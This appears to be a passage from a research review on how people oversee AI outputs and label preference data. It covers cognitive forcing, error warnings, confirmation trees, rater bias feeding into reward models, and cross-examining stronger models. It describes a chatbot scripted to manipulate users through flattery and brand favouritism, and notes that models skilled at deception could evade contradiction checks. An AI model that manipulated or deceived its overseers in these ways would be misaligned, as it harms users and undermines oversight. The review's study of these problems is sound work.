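| High need for cognition, complete decision correct | 2% | 11% |
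| Low need for cognition, complete decision correct | 3% | 6% |

The half of participants who like thinking more and the half who like it less both became much better at finding the ingredient to remove. Only the first half improved significantly on the complete decision, and the claim that forcing mainly helps people who like to think is based on this result. But the paper tests each half separately, and a significant result in only one half doesn't establish that forcing helped that half more.

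The high half, who seem to have gained most from the forcing designs, liked and trusted them less than plain explanations. The low half showed no such difference.

Other evidence on this trait is mixed. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes earlier work in which people high in need for cognition made better decisions with AI support, and gained more from seeing an explanation without a recommendation. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy between people high and low in the trait when they judged loan applications with an AI's help. That result concerns overall accuracy, not the benefit of forcing.

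Dislike could matter more at work than in a 15-minute experiment. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a commentator named Riva expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate demanding systems when the stakes are high, but expects people to abandon them in routine decisions. Preference labelling is routine, and although paid raters can't abandon the form, they can type the first thing that comes to mind.

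### Later tests of forcing

Partial explanations are a gentler form of forcing. They show part of the AI's solution and leave the person to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. People saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

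*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) found that people relied less on wrong answers when given partial explanations than when given none, but full explanations worked better still. If the benefit came only from making people do some of the work, full explanations should have worked worse than partial ones.

This is probably because a full solution to these tasks is easy to check. Following a marked route and adding up the distances takes less effort than searching the whole network. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also describe five earlier studies, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For some outputs, a developer may therefore achieve more by making the work easier to check than by making the overseer think harder. For example, an AI agent could list the refunds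 it had processed, with the amounts before and after.

In a 2026 experiment by Vejandla, Ray and colleagues, 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, with biased recommendations from an AI. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, none of three forcing measures reduced the influence of that bias, and the failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition.

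The result may differ from the meal experiment's because the tasks differ. Looking longer at a photograph can help someone spot the bread, but spending longer on a description of a psychiatric patient may not reveal whether that person will become violent, so extra thinking is less useful for correcting the AI. Ghosh and colleagues' "assumptions" and "what if" prompts, which are also a kind of forcing, had unclear results on AI-written plans.

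### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes even less time than a 30-second delay. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested several wordings of a warning in three experiments with 175, 198 and 243 people. Participants imagined that they were clinicians and classified pictures of tissue as healthy or diseased by whether dark or light cells were in the majority. The disease was fictitious, and participants had to pass a practice round, so they knew how to find the right answer.

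An AI then labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, always the ones with the same narrow majority of one colour. The table shows how often people misclassified those ten.

| What people read beforehand | With this message | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the AI's recommendations are wrong (experiment 1) | 13% | 29% |
| 80% of the AI's recommendations are correct (experiment 1) | 20% | 29% |
| AI systems can be biased and make mistakes (experiment 2) | 17% | 30% |
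| The same general warning (experiment 3) | 32% | 35% |

The two messages in the first experiment gave the same information, and the one about errors seems to have worked better. But the difference wasn't significant, so the experiment only weakly supports the paper's advice to emphasise errors instead of accuracy.

The general warning worked in the second experiment but had almost no effect in the third, which repeated the second with new participants. Removing the AI would have helped far more than the warning did. In the third experiment, some participants read the warning but classified the samples without an AI, and they got only 4% of the same ten samples wrong. Over all 60 samples, people who read the warning made errors on about 6% with the AI and about 3% without it.

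This comparison suits the task because people did better at it than the AI. But overseers often check a system that does better than they would alone, and in those cases removing the system isn't a sensible remedy.

People's own estimates help explain why warnings do so little. In the first experiment, participants who had read nothing about the AI's reliability estimated afterwards that it was wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%. They had noticed that it made mistakes but copied many of them anyway. Warnings also failed in the older anchoring experiments.

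In the first experiment, people who read about the AI's errors did not misclassify more of the samples that it had labelled correctly, as they might have if the warnings had only made them more suspicious. They seem to have become better at telling right labels from wrong ones, presumably because they could compare each label with the cells on the screen. A rater who knows nothing about blood-pressure drugs cannot check an answer about them in this way, so the same warning could only make that rater reject more answers, right and wrong alike, or have no effect.

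In the third experiment, people who had used the AI kept making some of its errors after the researchers switched it off. Those who had used it without a warning misclassified 24% of the samples of the type it had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for people who had never used the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning protected people from picking up the AI's bias, but the difference between 15% and 24% was not statistically significant.

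All these warnings came before the task began. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried warning people during the task, at the moment something went wrong. In their experiment, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to manipulate them at certain points, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation for manipulation.

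Without help, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. With a warning at the moment of detection, they followed 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ significantly from either other figure. A briefing beforehand, much like a short AI-literacy lesson, didn't significantly reduce compliance. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment can't show that requiring a written response did harm, but it provides no evidence that adding one helps.

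The timely warning did not make people better at recognising manipulation. Although they could flag suspicious messages, 80% never flagged a manipulative one. They may just have become more cautious. The compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations, so they can't show whether people also turned down good advice.

Unlike a fixed prompt, this kind of warning also identifies which output to doubt. It is closer to a second opinion than to a reminder, and its value depends on how often the program that gives it is right.

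### Why answering first can backfire

Answering first keeps the model's answer from influencing the overseer's own estimate. In the building example, an overseer who has to write down an estimate before seeing the model's 14 weeks writes 25 instead of 17. They reach that figure without searching for facts that support 14, and the eleven-week difference is hard to overlook. Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw the AI's recommendation after making their own decision.

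Answering first causes trouble when the first answer is wrong. Suppose the rater in the ibuprofen example first has to write down whether the two drugs are safe together, and writes "yes". Answer B then mentions the kidney risk. The rater might have accepted this as new information if they hadn't answered first, but now it contradicts what they just wrote, so they welcome a reason to dismiss it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger's participants reacted in much the same way once they had stated a position.

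The figures from Berger and colleagues fit this worry. People who had already answered usually rejected the AI's correct advice when it contradicted them. There is no matching figure for people who saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much of this stubbornness came from answering first. But the figures do show that people who have their own answer are often at greater risk of sticking with it when it's wrong than of accepting a wrong answer from the AI.

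Some first answers are too weak to protect people from an AI's errors. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), 34 employees of a large company wrote replies to questions about staff policies, as training data for a chatbot. In some tasks, one group wrote a reply before seeing the AI's draft. One member of this group first wrote that they did not have the information. After reading a false draft, they submitted its claim in slightly different words.

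Other participants kept a right answer and added the AI's wrong one to it. One wrote that an employee could of course use the company credit card for a private hotel booking, and then told them to use their own. False drafts lowered the quality of the replies, and neither answering first nor two other forcing steps significantly reduced this effect. With about eleven people per group, though, the study could have detected only a large benefit. When the output is text, people don't have to choose between their own answer and the AI's, so the final version can contain both even if they conflict.

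Answering first also takes the effort that the AI was supposed to save. An overseer who had to write a program before reading the agent's version would gain little from having the agent. Answering a smaller question first could preserve some of the benefit. For example, before opening the code that reconciles a member's charges, the overseer could work out by hand what the total should be after one payment and one refund. They would then have an independent figure to compare with the program's result, without having written an entire program that they might want to defend.

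### Combining independent answers

If people resist good advice once they have an answer and absorb bad advice when they don't, another option is to stop asking them to weigh advice. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that does this, called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

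Let h be the chance that a person is right and a the chance that the AI is right. If everyone's errors are independent and both people are equally good, the procedure is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. In the second, the AI is wrong and both people are right. In the third, the first person is wrong, but the AI and the second person are right.

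Suppose people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The three terms are then 56%, 9.8% and 16.8%, which add up to 82.6%. Suppose instead that one person sees the AI's advice and, when it contradicts them, follows it as often as people did in the real data (34% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong). That person ends up right about 75% of the time, worse than the AI alone.

The real data showed a smaller advantage in the same direction. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Berger and colleagues calculated this by recombining decisions that people had already made, so nobody had worked under the procedure. The tree also used more labour, because it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. Some of its advantage may come from that extra person and not from keeping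 the answers apart.

The tree's more serious drawback for oversight is that it lets through more of the AI's errors than advice does. It was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. In those cases, second judges sided against the AI in only 47% of disagreements, whereas people who had seen its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Cases that mislead an AI may tend to mislead people too. If the first person makes the same mistake as the AI, nobody looks at the case again.

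If these differences held when the AI was wrong in 10% of cases, then in every 1,000 cases the tree would prevent about 94 mistakes where the AI was right and add about 12 where it was wrong. The tree would be the better choice unless an added mistake was more than about eight times as harmful as a prevented one. A clinic that reads routine scans might accept that tradeoff, but a team looking for rare and dangerous outputs might not.

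The tree also needs people who can do the task without help. In one dataset, people correctly judged whether hotel reviews were genuine only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. The tree did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons on that dataset, because the second judge was little better than chance. Berger and colleagues suggest saving scarce experts for the disagreements. In their analysis, when the first judge was weak, a strong second judge made the result 17 points more accurate than AI advice would have, while a weak one made it about one point less accurate.

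## Prompts for people who label data and rate preferences

Combining several people's answers helps when they make different mistakes. Developers who collect preference labels rely on this, expecting individual raters' carelessness to mostly cancel out over thousands of labels. But if most raters favor long, confident answers, that bias won't cancel out, and the reward model will learn to treat length and confidence as signs of quality.

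### From a rater's bias to a trained model

Reward models usually learn from labels through a simple rule about how people choose. Each answer has a reward, r, which stands for how good the rater would find it without any bias. The probability that the rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

If the two answers are equally good, the rater has a 50% chance of picking either one. The number β, often called the rationality parameter, sets how closely choices follow the difference in quality. At β = 0 the rater chooses at random, and at a very high β the rater almost always picks the better answer. With β = 1, an answer that is better by 1 wins 73% of the time.

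In training, the developer starts with the choices and uses this rule to find the rewards that make them most probable. If 73% of labels favour A, the fitted reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for the alternative.

Now suppose that raters share a liking for long answers, and that A is the longer one. This adds a bias, b, to A's side:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B + b)))

Suppose β = 1, A is worse than B by 0.5, and the bias towards A is b = 1. The bias then outweighs the difference in quality, and 62% of labels favour the worse answer.

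| Shared bias (b) | Labels that favour A | Chance that most of 7 raters favour A | Chance that most of 101 raters favour A | What the reward model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 75% | 99% | A is better by 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | A and B are equally good |
| 0 | 38% | 25% | 1% | A is worse by 0.5 |

When raters tend to favour the wrong answer, collecting more labels makes that answer look more certain. A developer who sees 101 raters lean towards A has good statistical reason to believe them.

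In the middle row, halving the bias removes the wrong lesson but doesn't supply the right one, even though halving a bias would be a respectable result by the standards of the anchoring experiments. The benefit is clearer across many pairs, because a bias of 1 reverses the majority verdict whenever the longer answer is worse by less than 1, while a bias of 0.5 does so only when it is worse by less than 0.5.

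The same thing happens with real people when they share an error. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, individual students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and the miss rate rose as the researchers went from one vote to majority votes of three, five and seven. When 90% of the images showed cancerous cells, individuals called more than half of the healthy cells cancerous, and larger groups did so more often. Wherever individuals erred less than half the time, larger groups made fewer errors.

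Training can exaggerate the bias in the labels. In a simulation from *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, a quarter of the labels favoured the correct answer, and the rest favoured one that showed a known bias, such as anchoring. A language model trained on those labels in the standard way gave the correct answer only about 1.7% of the time. Training a model to earn the highest reward pushes it to give the top-scoring answer almost every time, even if the second-best scores nearly as well. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, which limits the effect but doesn't reverse it.

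### A prompt can add a bias of its own

Every rater sees the same prompt at the same point in the task, so it is likely to affect their judgement in similar ways. Suppose the form includes the warning "Be careful: confident answers are often wrong." Raters become suspicious of confident answers and score whichever answer sounds more confident 1 point lower.

In the example, A is both long and confident. Raters' suspicion of confidence cancels their liking for length, so the share of labels favouring A drops from 62% to 38%, and the prompt seems to have removed the bias completely. But the same prompt can distort a comparison between two answers of equal length, where C is confident and correct and D hedges. C is better by 0.5, so 62% of raters would choose it without the prompt, but only 38% do with it. The reward model learns from these labels that hedging is good, and the trained model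 starts to hedge even when it is right.

A developer who tested the prompt only on long, confident, wrong answers would not notice if it also led raters to mark down confident answers that were better. The test needs pairs in which the confident answer is the better one, just as a checking experiment needs correct outputs. A prompt that shifts everyone's threshold in a checking task does similar harm when people label data or rate preferences, and a model trained on their judgments then repeats the shift for every user.

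Asking raters for evidence seems less likely to have this effect than warning them about style. The question "Which claim in each answer did you check?", for example, doesn't seem to favour either confident or hesitant answers. But raters may find short answers easier to check and so start to prefer them.

### What the labels cannot reveal

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that, under the usual choice rule, a developer cannot measure the bias from the labels and subtract it if every answer has its own unknown quality and a fixed length. For example, 62% of labels favour answer A if it is worse by 0.5 and there is a bias of 1 in its favour, but also if it is better by 0.5 and there is no bias. More comparisons cannot separate the two cases.

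Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from language models acting as judges. Different bias values gave exactly the same fit to the data, even after they increased the number of comparisons 26-fold. They didn't test human judges, but the argument depends only on the choice rule, which developers also apply to human labels.

The result undermines judging a prompt by whether it lowers the share of labels favouring long answers. A prompt that lowers this share may have removed a bias, or it may have made raters undervalue answers that are long because they contain more. Statistical corrections for length avoid this problem by assuming that length and quality are unrelated. In Xu and colleagues' tests, such a correction helped when length and quality were weakly correlated, but did harm once the correlation passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

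They propose two solutions. One is to get trusted labels for a small sample and check whether the correction improves agreement with them. With at least ten trusted labels, no harmful correction passed this check in 6,000 decisions, though the data are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6%. The other is to show judges the same content at two lengths.

The second method would suit a trial of debiasing prompts well. If two versions of an answer contain the same information, any consistent preference for one shows the bias directly. In the worked example, raters with b = 1 would choose the longer version 73% of the time. A good prompt would bring that to 50%. If it fell to 40%, the prompt would have created a bias towards short answers. But the extra text has to be plausible. Xu and colleagues found that one model, GPT-4o-mini, always preferred an answer with elaborate but empty phrasing,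 yet judges marked down obvious padding. If people are similar, a prompt that asks them about length may target the wrong feature.

### Correcting an error or changing a preference

The ibuprofen question has a factual answer, so a rater who switches from the reassuring answer to the one that mentions the kidneys has corrected an error. Suppose instead that the two answers are condolence messages, one long and warm and the other short and plain. The prompt asks, "If the first message were only two sentences long, would you still prefer it?" and the rater switches to the short one. It isn't clear that the rater's judgment has improved. The rater may have liked the long message because grieving people deserve more than two sentences.

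Ghafouri and colleagues sort such cases by what lies behind the label. Some labels express a stable preference, some express a preference the rater put together on the spot from whatever seemed relevant, and some express no preference at all. A label can also come from a fault in the measurement, as when a rater misreads the task.

The researchers looked at 44 cases from an existing dataset in which the same person had scored the same exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They judged that 25 involved no real preference. In one, a rater gave an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another 14 looked like preferences made up on the spot. One person scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers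 had picked out inconsistent cases, so the proportions are weak evidence about labels in general, and sorting the cases took some guesswork.

When a rater has no preference, a prompt can't uncover one, and a "no opinion" button would help more. If the rater is forming a preference on the spot, the prompt becomes one more influence on it. For example, the question about two sentences draws attention to length, while a question about kindness would draw attention to warmth. The rater might answer both sincerely but choose a different output depending on which one was asked.

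Consistency tests can detect some of this. A developer can show raters the same pair of answers again a week later, swap the order of the answers, or reword the request. Ghafouri and colleagues found that when raters judged the harmfulness of differently worded requests with the same meaning, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. A prompt that reduced these differences would be some improvement, and a developer could measure the change without an answer key.

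A consistent rater isn't necessarily a good one. Somebody who always prefers the longer answer will make the same choice every time they see the same pair. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer also had emotional support in mind. That rater needs a clearer definition of "helpful", and a debiasing prompt would wrongly treat the disagreement as a bias.

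A developer could reasonably judge a changed preference by whether the rater stands by it. Some days later, the developer could show raters both of their choices, without the prompt, and ask which they endorse and why. If they return to their first choice, the prompt probably swayed them without improving their judgment. This would be too expensive to do for every label but feasible for a sample. It also avoids defining an unbiased answer as one the developer thinks is good.

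### Changing the question that raters answer

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see a debiasing prompt while comparing language-model answers, then measured its effect on their labels. The nearest evidence comes from a driving game that Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* to test whether training people or rewording the question would change the preferences they reported.

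Participants learned that each move in the game lost them a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the goal earned 50. They then compared pairs of short recorded drives. People can judge a drive by adding up the points it earned or by asking how good the driver's decisions were. A drive that picks up a coin while heading away from the goal does well by the first method and badly by the second. Reward-learning software has to be built on an assumption about which method people use, and the researchers wanted to make people's choices fit that assumption.

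Everybody in the comparison groups read "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups read one of these questions:

| Question | How it was meant to make people judge | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | By the points earned | Small shift in the intended direction (p < 0.05) |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | By the quality of the decisions | No significant shift |
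| "Which path do you prefer to start with?" | By the points earned and the prospects at the end | No significant shift as intended, but a significant one towards judging the decisions |

The third question appeared only in a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places. Its few words changed people's labels, but not as the researchers had planned, which is a warning to anyone who writes prompts.

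These results come from only nine or ten people per group. The statistical tests also compared individual labels, so they appear to count fifty choices by one person as fifty separate pieces of evidence. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the p-values indicate.

Training had bigger effects. The researchers taught each group one of the two methods, with worked examples and practice, and both groups then followed their method more closely than an untrained group did. When people had to apply their method to a different game, only those who had learned to add up points still showed a significant shift. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating the quality of decisions had tired the other group.

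Getting people to follow the intended rule more closely didn't always produce a better reward function, either. In the original game, people trained to add up points did so more faithfully than the comparison group, yet the software learned less useful rewards from their labels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a technical weakness of learning from points alone. A trial of debiasing prompts should therefore also train a reward model on the labels and test it, since checking only the labels would miss a failure like this.

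These interventions weren't debiasing prompts in the usual sense, because nobody had shown that the original preferences were mistaken. The game also had a known scoring system, which most conversations lack.

Another hint comes from ordinary crowdwork. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a study that reduced bias in subjective labelling by telling workers to consider society's opinions and to keep their own biases out of the task. Telling workers to keep their biases out resembles the appeal to fairness that worked less well than considering the opposite in Lord and colleagues' experiments. Asking them to consider society's opinions may have helped more, but it also changes what the label means, because workers who report what society thinks are no longer reporting their own preferences. The developer needs to decide which of the two to collect.

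### Checking values that an AI suggested

Much data labelling now starts with an AI's suggestion, which a person accepts or corrects. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment on this practice that the International AI Safety Report summarises. In it, 2,784 online workers checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. They typically saw a company's emissions for 2020 "according to the AI" and had to say whether the figure was correct. In fact the researchers had chosen the figures and planted the errors.

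Each person checked ten tables. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to test whether first impressions mattered. The results come from the other seven, four of which were wrong. Beck and colleagues also varied whether people who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75.

People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but made fewer false rejections. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the others (p = 0.028), but a regression controlling for age, attitudes and other characteristics found no difference.

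Beck and colleagues attribute this to effort, because saying "correct" took one click and saying "incorrect" meant more work. They recommend having one group judge the figures and another correct them. The results also allow a more favourable explanation, in which someone who has to find the right figure may search the table, fail to find a better one and realise that the AI was right. In that case, the requirement works a little like asking people to name a believable alternative.

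Either way, the change would probably look better in ordinary use. Accuracy held steady or rose even though most of the scored suggestions were wrong, so the rate of false rejections must have fallen by more percentage points than the rate of missed errors rose. If the AI had been right nine times out of ten, the same changes would have improved accuracy more. They would still be unwelcome where a missed error could do serious harm.

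The timing of a debiasing prompt can favor one answer over another. If raters are asked "Why?" only after they reject an output, rejecting takes more work than accepting, however well the question is worded. Asking only after they accept has the opposite effect. Asking for a reason before raters choose, or after either choice, avoids rewarding one answer with less work.

The bonus had no meaningful effect on any measure, and neither did the first three suggestions. The bonus was small and most people had no chance of winning it, so a larger one might have worked. But people may also have been doing their best already. They caught 82% of misspelt figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company. In another table, the AI's figure was right but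 looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and just 21% of people accepted it.

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so having them available wasn't enough, and telling people to be careful would hardly have helped. A prompt might do better if it turned the relevant rule into a question, such as "Does this figure cover the whole company or only some of its sites?" That's closer to a checklist than to a general debiasing prompt.

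People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct figures. Suspicion helped when four of the seven suggestions were wrong, but it might not help with a more reliable system. Fewer than half of the participants had answered the survey on attitudes, and researchers can't randomly assign scepticism, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. The result doesn't show that a prompt that makes people sceptical for ten minutes would make them equally accurate.

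### Correcting for bias after collection

A developer can also leave raters alone and change how much their labels count. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this by giving each label its own β. A language model reads the question, the two answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability, D, that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The label's β is then

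β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which a label starts to lose much of its weight, and k sets how sharply it does so. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a label with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.8 gets 0.05. The first has roughly twenty times as much pull on the reward model early in training.

The method weights each label by the rater's choice as well as the question. If a question tempts people into a well-known fallacy and a rater avoids it, that label keeps its full weight. Discounting every label on a tricky question would also discount the most informative ones.

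In the simulation where standard training gave 1.7% correct answers, the adjusted version gave 67.6%, and the same model with neither kind of training gave 42.4%. These effects are large, but the labels were artificial. The researchers used multiple-choice questions designed to provoke particular biases, and marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. Real raters' mistakes are harder to separate, because a rater may be tired, prefer long answers and lack knowledge of the subject all at once.

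The method also depends on the language model recognising the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the trained model's answers improved by over 80 percentage points. For four kinds that it identified at close to chance, they improved by at most one point. The language model also needed 20 examples with known answers for each kind of bias, which the researchers used to find where its judgements were reversed. If the language model favours elaborate answers as the raters do, which GPT-4o-mini did in Xu and colleagues' tests, it would presumably miss that bias in their labels.

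The paper also raises a moral objection to its own approach, that discounting people's choices because software classifies them as biased can be paternalistic. It responds that people have true preferences that bias conceals, and that it intervenes only where decades of psychology have documented the errors. This defence is persuasive for a probability question with a single right answer, but much less so for the condolence messages, where Ghafouri and colleagues would doubt that people had a settled preference for bias to conceal.

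The developer can undo a correction, because the original labels still exist, but not the effect of a prompt, which changes the label before anybody records it. To have a comparison, the developer would have to collect a random share of labels without the prompt. However, correction can't supply knowledge. If most raters overlook the kidney risk, discounting their labels gives the reward model less misinformation but doesn't teach it about the risk. A prompt might lead a few raters to look the risk up.

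The two approaches can work together, as Epping and colleagues found in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Workers classified a stream of blood cells, 20% of them cancerous. The stream also included test images, after which workers learned whether they had been right. When half of the test images showed cancerous cells, instead of 20%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells in the rest of the stream. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced misses. Correcting the combined probabilities afterwards, using the test images, improved the labels further, and image classifiers trained on those labels detected the cells better and produced more accurate estimates of uncertainty.

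This evidence is unusually complete because it follows a change in the labelling process through to a trained model. But the task used images with known answers, and the researchers changed the feedback and the response format without adding a debiasing question. The balanced feedback worked partly by making people more willing to call a cell cancerous, which helped because Epping and colleagues knew which way the workers were erring. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends a different remedy for each fault in preference data, such as expert labels and fact-checking for fluent wrong answers, and comparisons that control for length when raters favour long answers.

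### Auditing the conditions of the work

Some biases may come from the job more than from the answers being rated. A rater who has spent the morning labelling violent material might be unusually drawn to comforting replies in the afternoon. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes looking for such effects by treating the quality a rater sees in an answer as dependent on the rater's state at the time. The reward model then learns an average of that perceived quality across the raters' states.

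If raters' moods vary independently, the effect resembles ordinary noise and shrinks as labels accumulate. But if a whole workforce is under strain for months, the average rating shifts. Agreement between raters would not reveal this, because their ratings would all have shifted in the same direction.

The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with five testable predictions and an audit plan, but has no data showing that strain changes preference labels. Most public evidence on strain among annotators comes from content moderation. The same workers may also do preference labelling and carry the strain over, but outsiders can rarely check. Public datasets usually omit hours worked, breaks and what a rater saw earlier, and some don't identify the rater at all. The proposed audit therefore also looks for traces in finished models, such as replies that offer intense emotional validation very early.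 That style could also have many other causes, including the training text or a deliberate choice by the developer.

A company could run a stronger test using its own records. It could repeat some pairs at the start and end of shifts, randomly vary which kind of work comes first, and check whether the same people's choices change. If they do, a debiasing prompt might be the wrong remedy, since it gives more work to people who are already worn out. Shorter shifts or a separate team for distressing material would address the cause.

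Task designers can also address other causes of bias. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* has 12 items to help the people who commission the work spot features likely to trigger anchoring or confirmation bias before labelling starts. For example, if the form always shows the longer answer first, the designer can set it to randomise the order, which is easier than asking every rater to resist the order's influence on every pair.

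## Prompts when the AI knows more than the overseer

Randomising the order of two answers helps raters who know enough to tell them apart, but not, for example, a rater who has never heard that ibuprofen can strain the kidneys. As models improve, more overseers will lack the knowledge they need. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, which examined four oversight games and found that every method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

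The case for giving such overseers a debiasing prompt rests on four claims:

1. Overseers go wrong because they don't look for evidence against the AI's answer.
2. They would find that evidence if they looked.
3. They would weigh it correctly once they had it.
4. Wrong answers are harder to defend than right ones, so a search turns up more against a wrong answer than against a right one.

A prompt can fail if any of these claims is false.

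### Cross-examining the model

The most direct evidence comes from *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments on people judging questions outside their expertise. The paper only outlines the first experiment; the details are in an extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025).

In the first experiment, 192 online workers each answered four two-option questions. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone, then talked with the language model GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right, and taught them ways to cross-examine it, such as resetting the conversation and rephrasing the question.

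Before the conversation, half of the participants could also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. This is a consider-the-opposite exercise in which the model supplies the reasons.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People before talking with the model | 55% |
| People who talked with the model | 69% |
| People who talked with the model and saw both arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

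The results do not show that the arguments helped. People without the arguments did significantly worse than the model alone (p = 0.003) and people with them did not (p = 0.37), but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two groups' improvements (p = 0.43).

The arguments did make people trust the model less. Someone who started out 50% sure of the model's answer would typically have ended up 74% sure with the arguments and 83% sure without them. The group with arguments was also more accurate when the model was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. They hadn't planned that analysis, though, so it needs repeating. The group without arguments did better on a measure that scores the stated probabilities, probably because the model was usually right.

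People scored lower than the model because they rejected more of its right answers than they corrected wrong ones. For each person, the researchers had picked three questions that the model got right and one that it got wrong. Participants corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, but their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also rejected about 100 of its 576 right ones. At those rates, questioning the model beats accepting every answer only if the model is wrong more than about a third of the time.

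The 72 successes show that some people can find evidence against an answer in a field they don't know. In 40 of these cases, they caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than current models, whose errors are probably harder to detect.

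### Twenty minutes of research

The main experiment gave people a far better chance of finding contrary evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers judged 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, at $17.50 per question. For each question, they first gave their own estimate. They then read an answer with reasoning from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and gave a second estimate. Finally, they researched online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a third.

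Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one item, people had to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single verb, and the first research question was about the exact meaning of one of those verbs. These people had a prompt tailored to each answer and more time than most raters get.

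People given the research questions were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them (p = 0.19). Scores varied little within each group, so a true benefit of more than about one percentage point is unlikely, at least for these 48 questions. In the first wave of participants, the research questions made people significantly less accurate, at 72% against 74%. In the second wave, where every correct answer earned a $15 bonus, the difference was not significant.

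Doing research made people in both groups more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Some increase is reasonable when a search finds no errors, because that is weak evidence that the answer is right. But competent searchers would expose some of the wrong answers and lose confidence in those, so their average confidence in wrong answers should fall. It rose, so people must have read too much into finding no errors or misunderstood what they found. One participant explained becoming more confident in a wrong answer by writing, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

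Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. In their view, people may have become surer of the final answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A capable model's wrong answer is especially dangerous here because most of its individual statements may be true. Someone who confirms five of them feels thorough, even if the mistake is in the sixth.

The research questions didn't protect against this. People who had them moved just as far towards the model's wrong answers as people who didn't, but less far towards its right ones. This was another unplanned analysis (p = 0.028), so the result may not hold.

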